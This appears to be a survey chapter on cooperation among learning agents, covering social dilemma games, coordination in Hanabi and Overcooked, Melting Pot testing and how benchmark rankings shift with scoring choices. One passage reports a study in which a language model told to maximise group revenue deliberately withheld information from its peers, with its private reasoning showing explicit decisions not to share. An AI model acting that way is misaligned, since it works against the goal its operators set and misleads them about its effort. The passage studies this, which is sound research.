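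The main Gathering experiment varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents fired most where apples were scarce or removals were long. The differences emerged early, and when an agent's firing rate changed later in training, it almost always rose.

To find out which classical game the agents were playing, Leibo and colleagues played cooperating and defecting policies against each other in each setting and built a payoff table from the average returns. For Gathering, the cooperators were trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors with scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, the cooperators were trained with a large group reward and a wide capture radius, and the defectors with a small one and a narrow radius.

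Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so its payoff (S) is lower than the payoff when both are aggressive (P). Wolfpack produced the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, depending on the setting.

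A table like this leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues also compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks. Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and to less defection in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. In both domains, the extra capacity favoured the more complicated behaviour. A Prisoner's Dilemma table doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a finding that more capable learners cooperate more, or less, may hold only for one kind of domain.

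### Shared resources and exclusion

In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, and restraint gets less attractive as the group grows. If leaving one apple unpicked produces four more later, after discounting, a lone agent gives up one apple and gains four. If twelve agents share those four equally, the agent that held back still gives up one apple but gains only a third of one.

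The speed of regrowth also affects whether an agent gains by leaving apples unpicked. In the version that Perolat and colleagues used, an apple has a 1% chance of regrowing at each step in an empty spot with one apple nearby, compared with 0.1% in SocialJax. For an agent with a per-step discount of 0.99, the next apple at that spot is worth about half as much as an apple now in Perolat's version, and less than a tenth as much in SocialJax. An agent on its own would therefore have much less reason to spare the last apple in a patch in SocialJax.

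In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, a lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, but groups got worse before they improved. At first, agents in a group moved at random and collected nearly as many apples as they ever would. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as much as at the start. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because agents had begun to shoot each other. This removed some agents, so fewer harvested at a time and the stock survived.

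When the researchers disabled the beam, agents frequently used up their apples before the episode ended. Fighting therefore raised the group's total. If the researchers had measured cooperation by how rarely agents fire, as in Gathering, this recovery would have looked like a decline in cooperation.

The beam also let agents keep others out. When only one of the twelve agents could fire, it guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably, and earned more than the others, which depleted most of the rest of the map. When all could fire, walled regions with a single entrance led to much more inequality than open ground, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of its apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up with that agent.

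### Payoffs by number of cooperators

A two-by-two table can't describe a group of five or twelve. For larger groups, researchers draw a Schelling diagram, which has two curves. One plots what an agent earns by cooperating, the other what it earns by defecting, both against the number of other agents that cooperate. The figures below are invented, for five agents in a domain like Clean Up where apples grow only if at least three agents clean the river:

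| Other agents cleaning | Payoff for cleaning | Payoff for staying in the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |

If exactly two others clean, an agent does better by joining them, because a third cleaner starts the apples growing. If three others already clean, it does better in the orchard. No agent gains by changing its behaviour when nobody cleans, or when exactly three do. With three cleaners, each agent would rather be one of the two that don't clean, as in Chicken, but a fourth cleaner would raise the group's total earnings from 30 to 36.

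Guo and colleagues used diagrams like this to measure greed and fear in SocialJax. Clean Up did need at least three cooperators. In Commons Harvest, the harm a single defector could do depended on the walls. On the open map, one defector badly hurt everyone else because it took the last apple in patch after patch. On the map with two closed rooms, it took more than one defector to do that much harm, since a lone defector that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

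Perolat and colleagues used the same method to compare agents that fired with agents that didn't. Late in training, an agent earned more by firing, no matter how many others did not fire, but the group's average was highest when seven agents did not fire.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) attributes its experimental findings to the difference between providing a public good, as in Clean Up, and showing restraint, as in Gathering. That difference also affects what a group has to learn, because agents can all follow the same rule of restraint, but in Clean Up they have to work out who cleans and when.

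### Sharing rewards in SocialJax and Coopetition-Gym

Guo and colleagues then measured how much the agents had to care about each other's rewards before they cooperated. In the table, 0 means that an agent counts only its own reward, and 1 means that it counts each partner's reward as much as its own. The entries are average returns:

| Domain | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
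| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The three harvest maps have the same regrowth rule, and selfish agents did about equally badly on all of them. At a prosocial weight of 0.25, agents on the open map gained almost nothing, while those on the map with single entrances more than doubled their return. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the walls, since restraint is harder when agents can't divide up the space. A researcher who tested mildly prosocial agents only on the open map would conclude that a little concern for others barely helps.

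The return in Clean Up peaked when concern was set to 0.5 and fell by almost half at 1, although the two middle results varied widely between runs. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell whether its own cleaning earned it, and can benefit from the others' work without cleaning. Agents can also hold back too much. In a separate test on the open harvest map, agents trained to be fully altruistic avoided picking apples so that others could have them, and collected 255, while agents with a common reward collected 420.

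Coopetition-Gym has no map, so differences between its four groups of domains come from the payoff rules. Pant and Yu trained 16 methods, first rewarding agents for their own payoff alone, then adding weighted shares of their partners' payoffs. They calculated what fraction of the return under the second reward came from the partners' shares. The median was 60% in the teamwork domains, 31% in the interdependence domains, 29% in the reciprocity domains and 24% in the trust domains.

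These percentages are hard to interpret as changes in behaviour. If two agents each earn 10 and weight each other's payoff at 0.5, counting the partner's payoff raises each agent's return from 10 to 15. The measure then gives 33%, though neither agent has acted differently. The agents' actions are better evidence. In the teamwork domains, where a simple analysis predicts free riding, agents that learned separately settled at 35% to 45% of full cooperation and stayed there throughout the episode.

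The domain's structure also affected which methods did well. When partners' payoffs were included, methods that train with information from all agents led by 5% in the interdependence domains. Methods in which each agent learns alone led by 8% in the trust domains and 12% in the teamwork domains. The difference in the reciprocity domains was too small to be sure of. Pant and Yu suggest that shared training helps less when trust or loyalty shifts as the agents act, because the shared estimate has to keep up with those changes. Switching from private to weighted rewards changed the leading type of method in 11 of the 20 domains.

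### When agents can't see who defected

Grim trigger only deters defection that somebody notices. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it is an equilibrium when players can see each other's actions and observations, and so detect defection with certainty. If the partner notices each defection only with probability $d$, the condition becomes

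$$\gamma \geq \frac{T-R}{(T-R) + d\,(R-P)}$$

With the standard payoffs, the required discount factor is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the fraction of defections the partner notices. It rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the partner misses half of all defections, and to 0.91 if it misses nine in ten. Agents that meet every 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.605 between meetings, can sustain cooperation only if they notice at least 65% of defections.

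An agent that can't see its partner's actions can monitor its own rewards instead. Under one possible rule Clifton lists, it starts punishing when they fall too far below what cooperation should bring. But rewards can also fall by chance. If a grim-trigger player wrongly detects a defection in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average. A more tolerant threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses small defections. Clifton suggests training more forgiving punishments, similar to tit-for-tat, and asks how cooperation deteriorates as agents see less of each other's actions.

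In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five. In one condition, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the other, the other players all looked alike, and players saw only their own contribution. People cleaned more and earned more when they could identify each other. They also took turns at the river more often, instead of dividing it into territories.

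Hughes and colleagues reproduced both effects with learners motivated by reputation. These learners lost reward for cleaning less than the group average, and about a fifteenth as much for cleaning more. The effect of anonymity is partly built in, because the anonymous condition corrupts the information this motivation depends on. Hughes and colleagues expect anonymity not to affect most other cooperative learners. For example, a learner penalized for unequal rewards doesn't need information about who received them.

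Visible identities can also help defectors. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 self-interested agents that chose their partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents saw only a candidate's identity and last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions, significantly lower than without identities. Defectors had learned to pick out the agents that always cooperated and avoid the ones that retaliated. When agents saw a candidate's last five or ten actions, cooperation rose above 50%, and identities no longer made a significant difference.

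Two differences may explain why the Clean Up players and Son and colleagues' agents produced opposite results. The agents could choose whom to exploit, but the players couldn't. The players also seem to have cared how they looked to others, which the agents didn't.

In a second experiment, Son and colleagues assigned partners at random from each agent's neighbours in a network. Most random networks with more than about a fifth of the possible links ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks, in which the typical path between two agents was longer, kept more cooperation. Impatience can't explain this, because the agents used a discount factor of 0.99, and with these payoffs grim trigger needs only 0.2 to sustain cooperation between two fixed partners. A likelier reason is that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same one twice in a row, so its action has little influence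 on how the next partner treats it.

### Unwilling or unable to cooperate

Agents that fail to cooperate may have learned that defecting pays, or they may never have learned how to cooperate, and a low score does not distinguish between the two.

Removing the conflict of interest while keeping the task helps show whether a group fails because the task is too hard. Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent could harvest sustainably, so the group's failure was not due to the task being too hard for the learner. SocialJax provides a similar control. On the open harvest map, the same method collected 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a common reward.

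The control is harder to interpret in Clean Up, where selfish agents scored 0 and may never have had evidence that cleaning would help. Hughes and colleagues found that, by the end of training, their learners' reputation penalty was tiny compared with the reward from apples. They think the penalty mainly helped the group discover cleaning. If so, selfish learners fail partly because they never discover it. A sharper test would start selfish learners from policies that already clean and check whether they stop cleaning.

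Language-model agents allow a more direct separation, because experimenters can take over part of the task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing cost nothing, and the instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. In one condition the system made all the requests, so that a model only had to share. In another it did all the sharing, so that a model only had to ask and submit. The figures are percentages of what perfect play would achieve, for three models from 2025:

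| Model | Ordinary runs | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well but was poor at asking and submitting, so its problem was competence. *CooperBench* (2026) describes similar failures in coding agents, which told each other their plans but didn't follow them. o3 showed the opposite pattern to Gemini, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that it withheld information. They also read the models' private reasoning and found explicit decisions not to share.

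With o3-mini, this test may count some inability as unwillingness to share. In ordinary runs, o3-mini's truthful replies amounted to 95% of the requests it received. When an automated system made the requests instead, asking every holder of every missing piece in every round, the group's output fell by two-thirds. A model that was simply unwilling to share should have withheld in both conditions, so o3-mini may have failed to keep up with the requests.

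## Does success with training partners carry over to strangers?

Agents that have learned to cooperate can still fail together because they learned to do it in different ways. Suppose two agents each pull a left or a right lever, and both earn 1 if they pull the same one and 0 if they don't. In self-play, a learner practises with a copy of itself. One training run might settle on the left lever and another on the right. An agent from either run earns 1 with its own copy, but agents from different runs earn 0 together.

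More training doesn't correct this, because the training partner always shares the habit. The two agents are rewarded for matching each other, even if a stranger couldn't have guessed which lever they would pull.

Researchers look for private conventions of this kind with a cross-play matrix. They train the same method several times from different random starting points, then pair every run with every other. Each entry is the score when the row's agent takes the first seat and the column's agent the second. Here is the matrix for three runs, two of which settled on the left lever:

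| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (left)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal average 1, and the cross-play scores in the other six entries average 0.33. The difference of 0.67 is the part of the training score that depended on having a familiar partner.

No pair in this matrix scored 0.33, so the individual entries are worth checking as well as the average. A block of high scores marks a group of runs that share a convention. If an agent's row and column are low but its diagonal entry is high, the agent has its own convention. If the diagonal entry is also low, the agent just plays badly.

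### Other-play and Hanabi

In Hanabi, scarce hints encourage teams to form private conventions. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) reports that even in a tiny version of the game, 30 self-play runs split between different conventions and miscoordinated when paired.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy for conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. In its example, two agents each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. The reward for a match is 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine because their reward is higher. Two separately trained agents then match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

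Other-play shuffles the labels of the nine identical levers for one partner during training. An agent that always pulls the third lever now finds its copy pulling any of the nine, so it averages 0.11 in training too. The 0.9 lever is the only one that shuffling leaves alone. Both agents learn to pull it, and so does every other agent trained this way. In symbols, other-play looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

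where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. The method can't help with the two levers at the start of this section. They are interchangeable, so every policy averages 0.5 under shuffling.

In Hanabi the card colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled those. Their base method was SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learner for Hanabi. They also tried it with an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable. They trained twelve agents for each combination and had every pair play 10,000 games, with a maximum score of 25:

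| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four look about equal on self-play scores alone. In one failed pairing of SAD agents, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

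One unusual agent can greatly lower a cross-play average. When Hu and colleagues dropped the worst of the twelve agents trained with the auxiliary task, the average rose from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged about half a point with the other eleven.

They then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, and two people played each deck so that both agents faced the same cards. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games.

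The self-play agent had earlier done fairly well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with runs of its own method that differed only in the random seed. High cross-play scores within one method therefore don't guarantee good play with people.

### Hanabi in 2025 and 2026

Cross-play between Hanabi agents is now close to solved, and it didn't take a specialised method. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used PPO, a standard learning algorithm that pays agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random. They raised the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 (0.08 with five players). After training they removed the randomness by having each agent take its most probable action:

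| Players | Low bonus: self-play | Low bonus: cross-play | High bonus: self-play | High bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A private signal is useful only if the partner responds to it reliably. While the bonus keeps the partner somewhat random, such signals are much less useful, and moves that make sense without a convention do comparatively better. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of the learner reaches the same policy from any starting point.

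But that policy can be poor. In one of their toy games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send one of two free signals, pay to show Bob the animal, or quit for 1. If showing costs 3, agents trained with a high bonus learn to show, which earns 7 with any sensible partner. If showing costs 8, it would still earn 2, but these agents quit because Bob answers too randomly during training for showing to be worthwhile. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could hardly play.

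Cross-play between seeds also leaves out differences in implementation, which matter in practice because two companies would write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule to produce 22 implementations of other-play for Yokai, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This supports the usual shortcut of testing only across seeds, at least for one method in one game.

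Partners that play like people remain harder. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players from 101,096 two-player games on a Hanabi website. They first trained a network to imitate the recorded moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from human play. Each method played 1,000 games with these stand-ins, and a team that made three mistakes got 0 for the game:

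| Method | Human games used in training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Stand-ins with each other | 101,096 | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning trains agents to take hints at face value. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. Other-play's median score of 19 is far above its mean, which suggests its agents usually coordinated well but lost many games outright. They avoid conventions based on arbitrary colour labels, but people's conventions also have other sources.

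### Cooking with people

An early study in the game Overcooked showed that self-play agents coordinate poorly with people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens and trained imitation models on the recordings. They trained one set of agents by self-play, one in a population of other agents, and one with an imitation model as the partner. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one type of agent.

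Agents trained with the human model earned significantly more than both other types. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking in one direction for a given part of the task, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

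Later work has tried to prepare agents for more kinds of partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tested agents in the ring kitchen. Only the agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner.

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested training one agent on many kitchens, hoping this would force it to learn more general ways of working together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* and found that training in varied environments doesn't prevent agents from forming private conventions. In a foraging task where two agents must meet at one of two goals, self-play agents trained on many layouts coped with new layouts but did worse with new partners. In one Overcooked position, some agents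 trained on many kitchens preferred to walk left with their onion, while others preferred to move up to the pot.

Their own method first trains several such agents, then trains a new one to work with all of them across many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the kitchen's next state, which partly depends on what its partner will do.

In the experiment, 73 people played a short game with each of six agents, in random order, in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average return and people rated it the most adaptable, even though, unlike four of the other five, it had never trained in either kitchen.

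The reason it won is less clear. Its training partners were no more varied than its rivals' on Zhang and colleagues' measure, scoring 0.30 against 0.43 for the most varied population. The prediction task contributed, since cross-play scores fell without it. Two kitchens are a narrow test of general teamwork, and Zhang and colleagues point to newer versions of the game in which cooks can't see everything.

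### Melting Pot's protocol

Melting Pot extends the same idea from team tasks to domains with mixed motives, where a stranger may have a different convention or may be out to exploit the newcomer. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, separate the physical world from the other agents in it:

- **Substrate:** the map, the objects and the rules. Learners can train on it for as long as they like.
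- **Background population:** agents that the designers trained in advance and keep hidden until the test.
- **Focal agents:** the agents under test, which can't go on learning during it.
- **Scenario:** a substrate with some places filled from the background population and the rest by focal agents.

The score is the average return of the focal agents alone. In resident mode they outnumber the background agents, so the test is whether the way they behave together still works with a few strangers present. In visitor mode they are outnumbered and usually have to adapt to the background agents' behavior. Another mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves as that agent does.

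In a berry-growing substrate, visiting agents sometimes score higher by giving up the colour they prefer. The sixteen players can replant unripe berries in another colour, and berries ripen faster the more of their colour there are. In one scenario, four visitors, the focal agents, join twelve background agents that plant green. The visitors get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for a green one, but berries ripen about twice as fast in an all-green field as in one that is half green and half red. A visitor would earn about 1.5 points in the divided field for every 2 in the all-green one, so it does better to give up on red. In a second scenario, the background agents plant red, so the same visitors don't have to give up their preferred colour.

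*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the test suite with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. The researchers trained three learning algorithms for a billion steps per agent, each in a selfish version and a version that shared rewards. In the Collaborative Cooking (an Overcooked relative), Running with Scissors (a spatial rock-paper-scissors) and Capture the Flag substrates, the agents failed to generalise and scored close to random play. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

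Agents that do well as a group in training can still do badly with strangers. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained on their own reward. The same was true on average in version 2.0, with important exceptions. In Clean Up, only the agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random, and they also did best in Commons Harvest on the open map.

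### The contest and its reanalysis

Twenty-three teams entered a Melting Pot contest whose final round used 51 hidden scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best entries had won by being cooperative. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with the social behaviour it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the sixteen labels, leaving out duplicates and labels that weren't associated with lower scores.

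Their model gives each entry a base chance $\rho$ and an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$. The expected score in scenario $i$ is a product of seven factors:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ makes demand } j\\ \rho & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did well where none of these demands applied. Their social abilities were mixed, and some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for following conventions, reciprocity and dealing with newcomers. The winner used a policy written by hand for the particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

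The finding about base chances is easier to trust than the one about abilities. In this model, an entry's ability depends on how much its score drops when a demand is present, so a weak entry can come out looking gifted. Here are two invented entries, with scores for scenarios that make no demands and scenarios that make only one:

| Entry | Score without the demand | Score with it | Base chance | Estimated ability |
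|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The weak entry gets the higher ability estimate even though it scores lower when the demand is present. This could account for some of the apparent cooperativeness of low scorers.

The labels are also too coarse to separate some abilities. "Time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism" applied to the same scenarios, so the estimate for time pressure could equally describe either of the others. Tešić and colleagues left several entries out of the ability profiles because the labels hardly predicted those entries' scores.

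### Is a hidden population enough?

Testing a learner with agents it has never met exposes private conventions that no amount of self-play would reveal, but someone has to choose those agents. Melting Pot uses green planters picked for their tendency to plant green, along with background agents that follow hand-written rules, such as one in Clean Up that cleans only if others do. A high score therefore shows only that an agent does well with the agents chosen for the test.

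A population of training partners can leave out a whole style of play without anyone intending it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an example from Overcooked. In a kitchen where tomato soup takes extra moves, a population trained for reward cooks only onion soup, and an agent trained with that population ruins the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. Testing the agent with partners produced by the same process would not have revealed the problem.

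The Hanabi stand-ins have a milder version of this problem, because the games used to build them all follow one website's family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that players mix and adapt these conventions, so the data contain many styles. That partly answers the concern, but the board game club members in Hu and colleagues' study may never have learned any of these conventions.

Secrecy also helps. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their stand-ins on a server and allow each registered entrant a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the stand-ins. Melting Pot's contest hid its scenarios too, but entrants knew the substrates, and the winner's handwritten policy shows how much that knowledge could help.

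Background agents also stop learning before the test begins. They can still react within a game, as the Hanabi stand-ins do when a partner makes an unexpected move, but unlike people, they don't learn from one game to the next. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents were at a smaller disadvantage with real people than with imitation models, and suggest that people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted to them. In a team task, a fixed population may therefore make an agent look worse than it would be with people. With mixed motives, it can make an agent look better, since fixed agents never learn to retaliate when exploited.

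Some researchers let the tested agent adapt as well. In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give it a few episodes with unfamiliar partners in grid versions of the Stag Hunt and Chicken, then score it on the reward it gets afterwards. Their agent guesses each partner's goal from the partner's moves and carries the guess into the next episode. It adapted better than LOLA and several other learners. A test like Melting Pot's doesn't measure learning between episodes, so an agent that starts badly but learns fast can rank below a mediocre one that never improves.

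## Why does the ranking of methods depend on the suite and the scoring?

A comparison on a suite produces a table with a row for each method and a column for each domain. To rank the methods, researchers must reduce each row to one number. They decide which domains to include, how to put different rewards on one scale, and which opponents to count. Any of these decisions can reverse the order of two methods.

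### Which domains the suite contains

Suppose method A scores 0.9 on every team task and 0.4 on every social dilemma, while method B scores 0.6 on both.

| Suite | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three team tasks, one dilemma | 0.775 | 0.6 | A |
| One team task, three dilemmas | 0.525 | 0.6 | B |

Method A leads whenever team tasks make up more than 40% of the suite. More training runs would make each score more accurate, but they wouldn't determine what that share should be.

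The ranking can also change within a single benchmark. Samvelyan and colleagues published their runs of four methods on 14 maps of SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, and QMIX came out ahead. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reanalysed those runs using only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard). On these maps, QMIX lost its lead over VDN, a simpler method, and VDN now learned from fewer samples. Gorsane and colleagues chose their six maps from 3,003 possible sets to make a point, so the result shows that a reversal is possible, but not how common it is. But papers in this field typically use six maps, and authors can choose them after seeing their results.

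### Putting scores on one scale

A reward of 10 in one domain can't sensibly be averaged with a reward of 50 in another. A common solution is min-max scaling, which scores the worst method in each domain 0, the best 1, and the others proportionally in between.

Suppose A scores 10 in one domain and 50 in another, while B scores 8 and 55. With only these two methods, each gets one 1 and one 0, so they tie. Adding a third method, C, breaks the tie in a direction that depends on C:

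| C's raw scores | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 52 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 | (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90 | (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.20 | B |
| 9 and 0 | (1 + 0.91)/2 = 0.95 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 | (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 | A |

C comes last both times. In one domain, C's score of zero widens the scale, which shrinks the gap between A and B there but leaves the gap in the other domain unchanged.

The Melting Pot contest used fixed reference points, so adding a new entrant does not change the other scores. Tešić and colleagues explain that the organisers scaled each score to the range covered by the Melting Pot 2.0 baseline methods. A score above 1 is better than the best baseline, and a score below 0 is worse than the worst. The ranking still depends on the choice of reference points. For example, if A scores 10 and 50 on two tests and B scores 8 and 55, A has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.675, when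 the baseline ranges are 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. When the ranges are 0 to 20 and 40 to 60, B has the higher average, 0.575 to 0.5.

A recent set of Melting Pot results appears to use the less stable kind of scaling. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that removes the cyclic part of the agents' joint learning step. It reports "normalized return" as a percentage for seven methods in ten scenarios. COMA, an older method, scores 0 in all ten, while one version of the new method scores 100 in seven, including all three that the main text presents.

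The description of the experiments gives no formula for the normalisation, but every scenario has at least one 0 and one 100, as min-max scaling over the seven methods would produce. If the scores were scaled this way, COMA's zeros mean only that no other method did worse, and its agents may still have earned some reward.

It would also mean that the percentages depend on whether COMA is included. Without COMA, MAPPO, the standard method that the new one builds on, would drop from 86% to 53% in Clean Up and from 78% to about 59% on average. The averages would stay in the same order, but the new method's lead over MAPPO would nearly double.

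In the same results, the ranking of MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, reverses depending on which scenarios are included. MAPPO averages 89.8 over the three scenarios in the main text, while HAPPO averages 85.8. Over all ten scenarios, HAPPO leads by 79.4 to 78.1. The standard errors on the ten-scenario averages are above 3 points, so the two methods are best treated as level.

### Which opponents take part

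When methods play each other, the entrants are also the test. Take three methods that beat each other in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Each averages 0. Then somebody enters a second copy of scissors:

| Method | Results against the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Beats both scissors, loses to paper | 0.33 |
| Paper | Beats rock, loses to both scissors | −0.33 |
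| Scissors (each copy) | Beats paper, loses to rock, draws with its copy | 0 |

Rock now looks best. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, because researchers routinely enter several variants of one method.

Elo ratings have the same weakness. Elo gives each player a rating $r$ and predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $1/(1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400})$. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with no cycle. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because most of the data come from close games against B.

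### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed letting a game set the weights. For methods that play each other, the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each win probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for an even match.
2. Imagine two players who each choose a mixture of methods and are paid the average log-odds of their own mixture beating the other's.
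3. Find the equilibrium of this game, which is a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Rate each method by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium puts a third of the weight on each method, and all three get a rating of 0. If a copy of scissors is added, the two scissors methods split a third of the weight, and every rating stays at 0.

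One player chooses a mixture of methods, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to keep the score as low as possible. The task player's mixture determines how much each task counts in the ranking. In the example of team tasks and dilemmas, the task player never puts more than 40% of the weight on team tasks, because A would then score more than 0.6. A therefore can't rank above B, even in a suite with a hundred team tasks and one dilemma.

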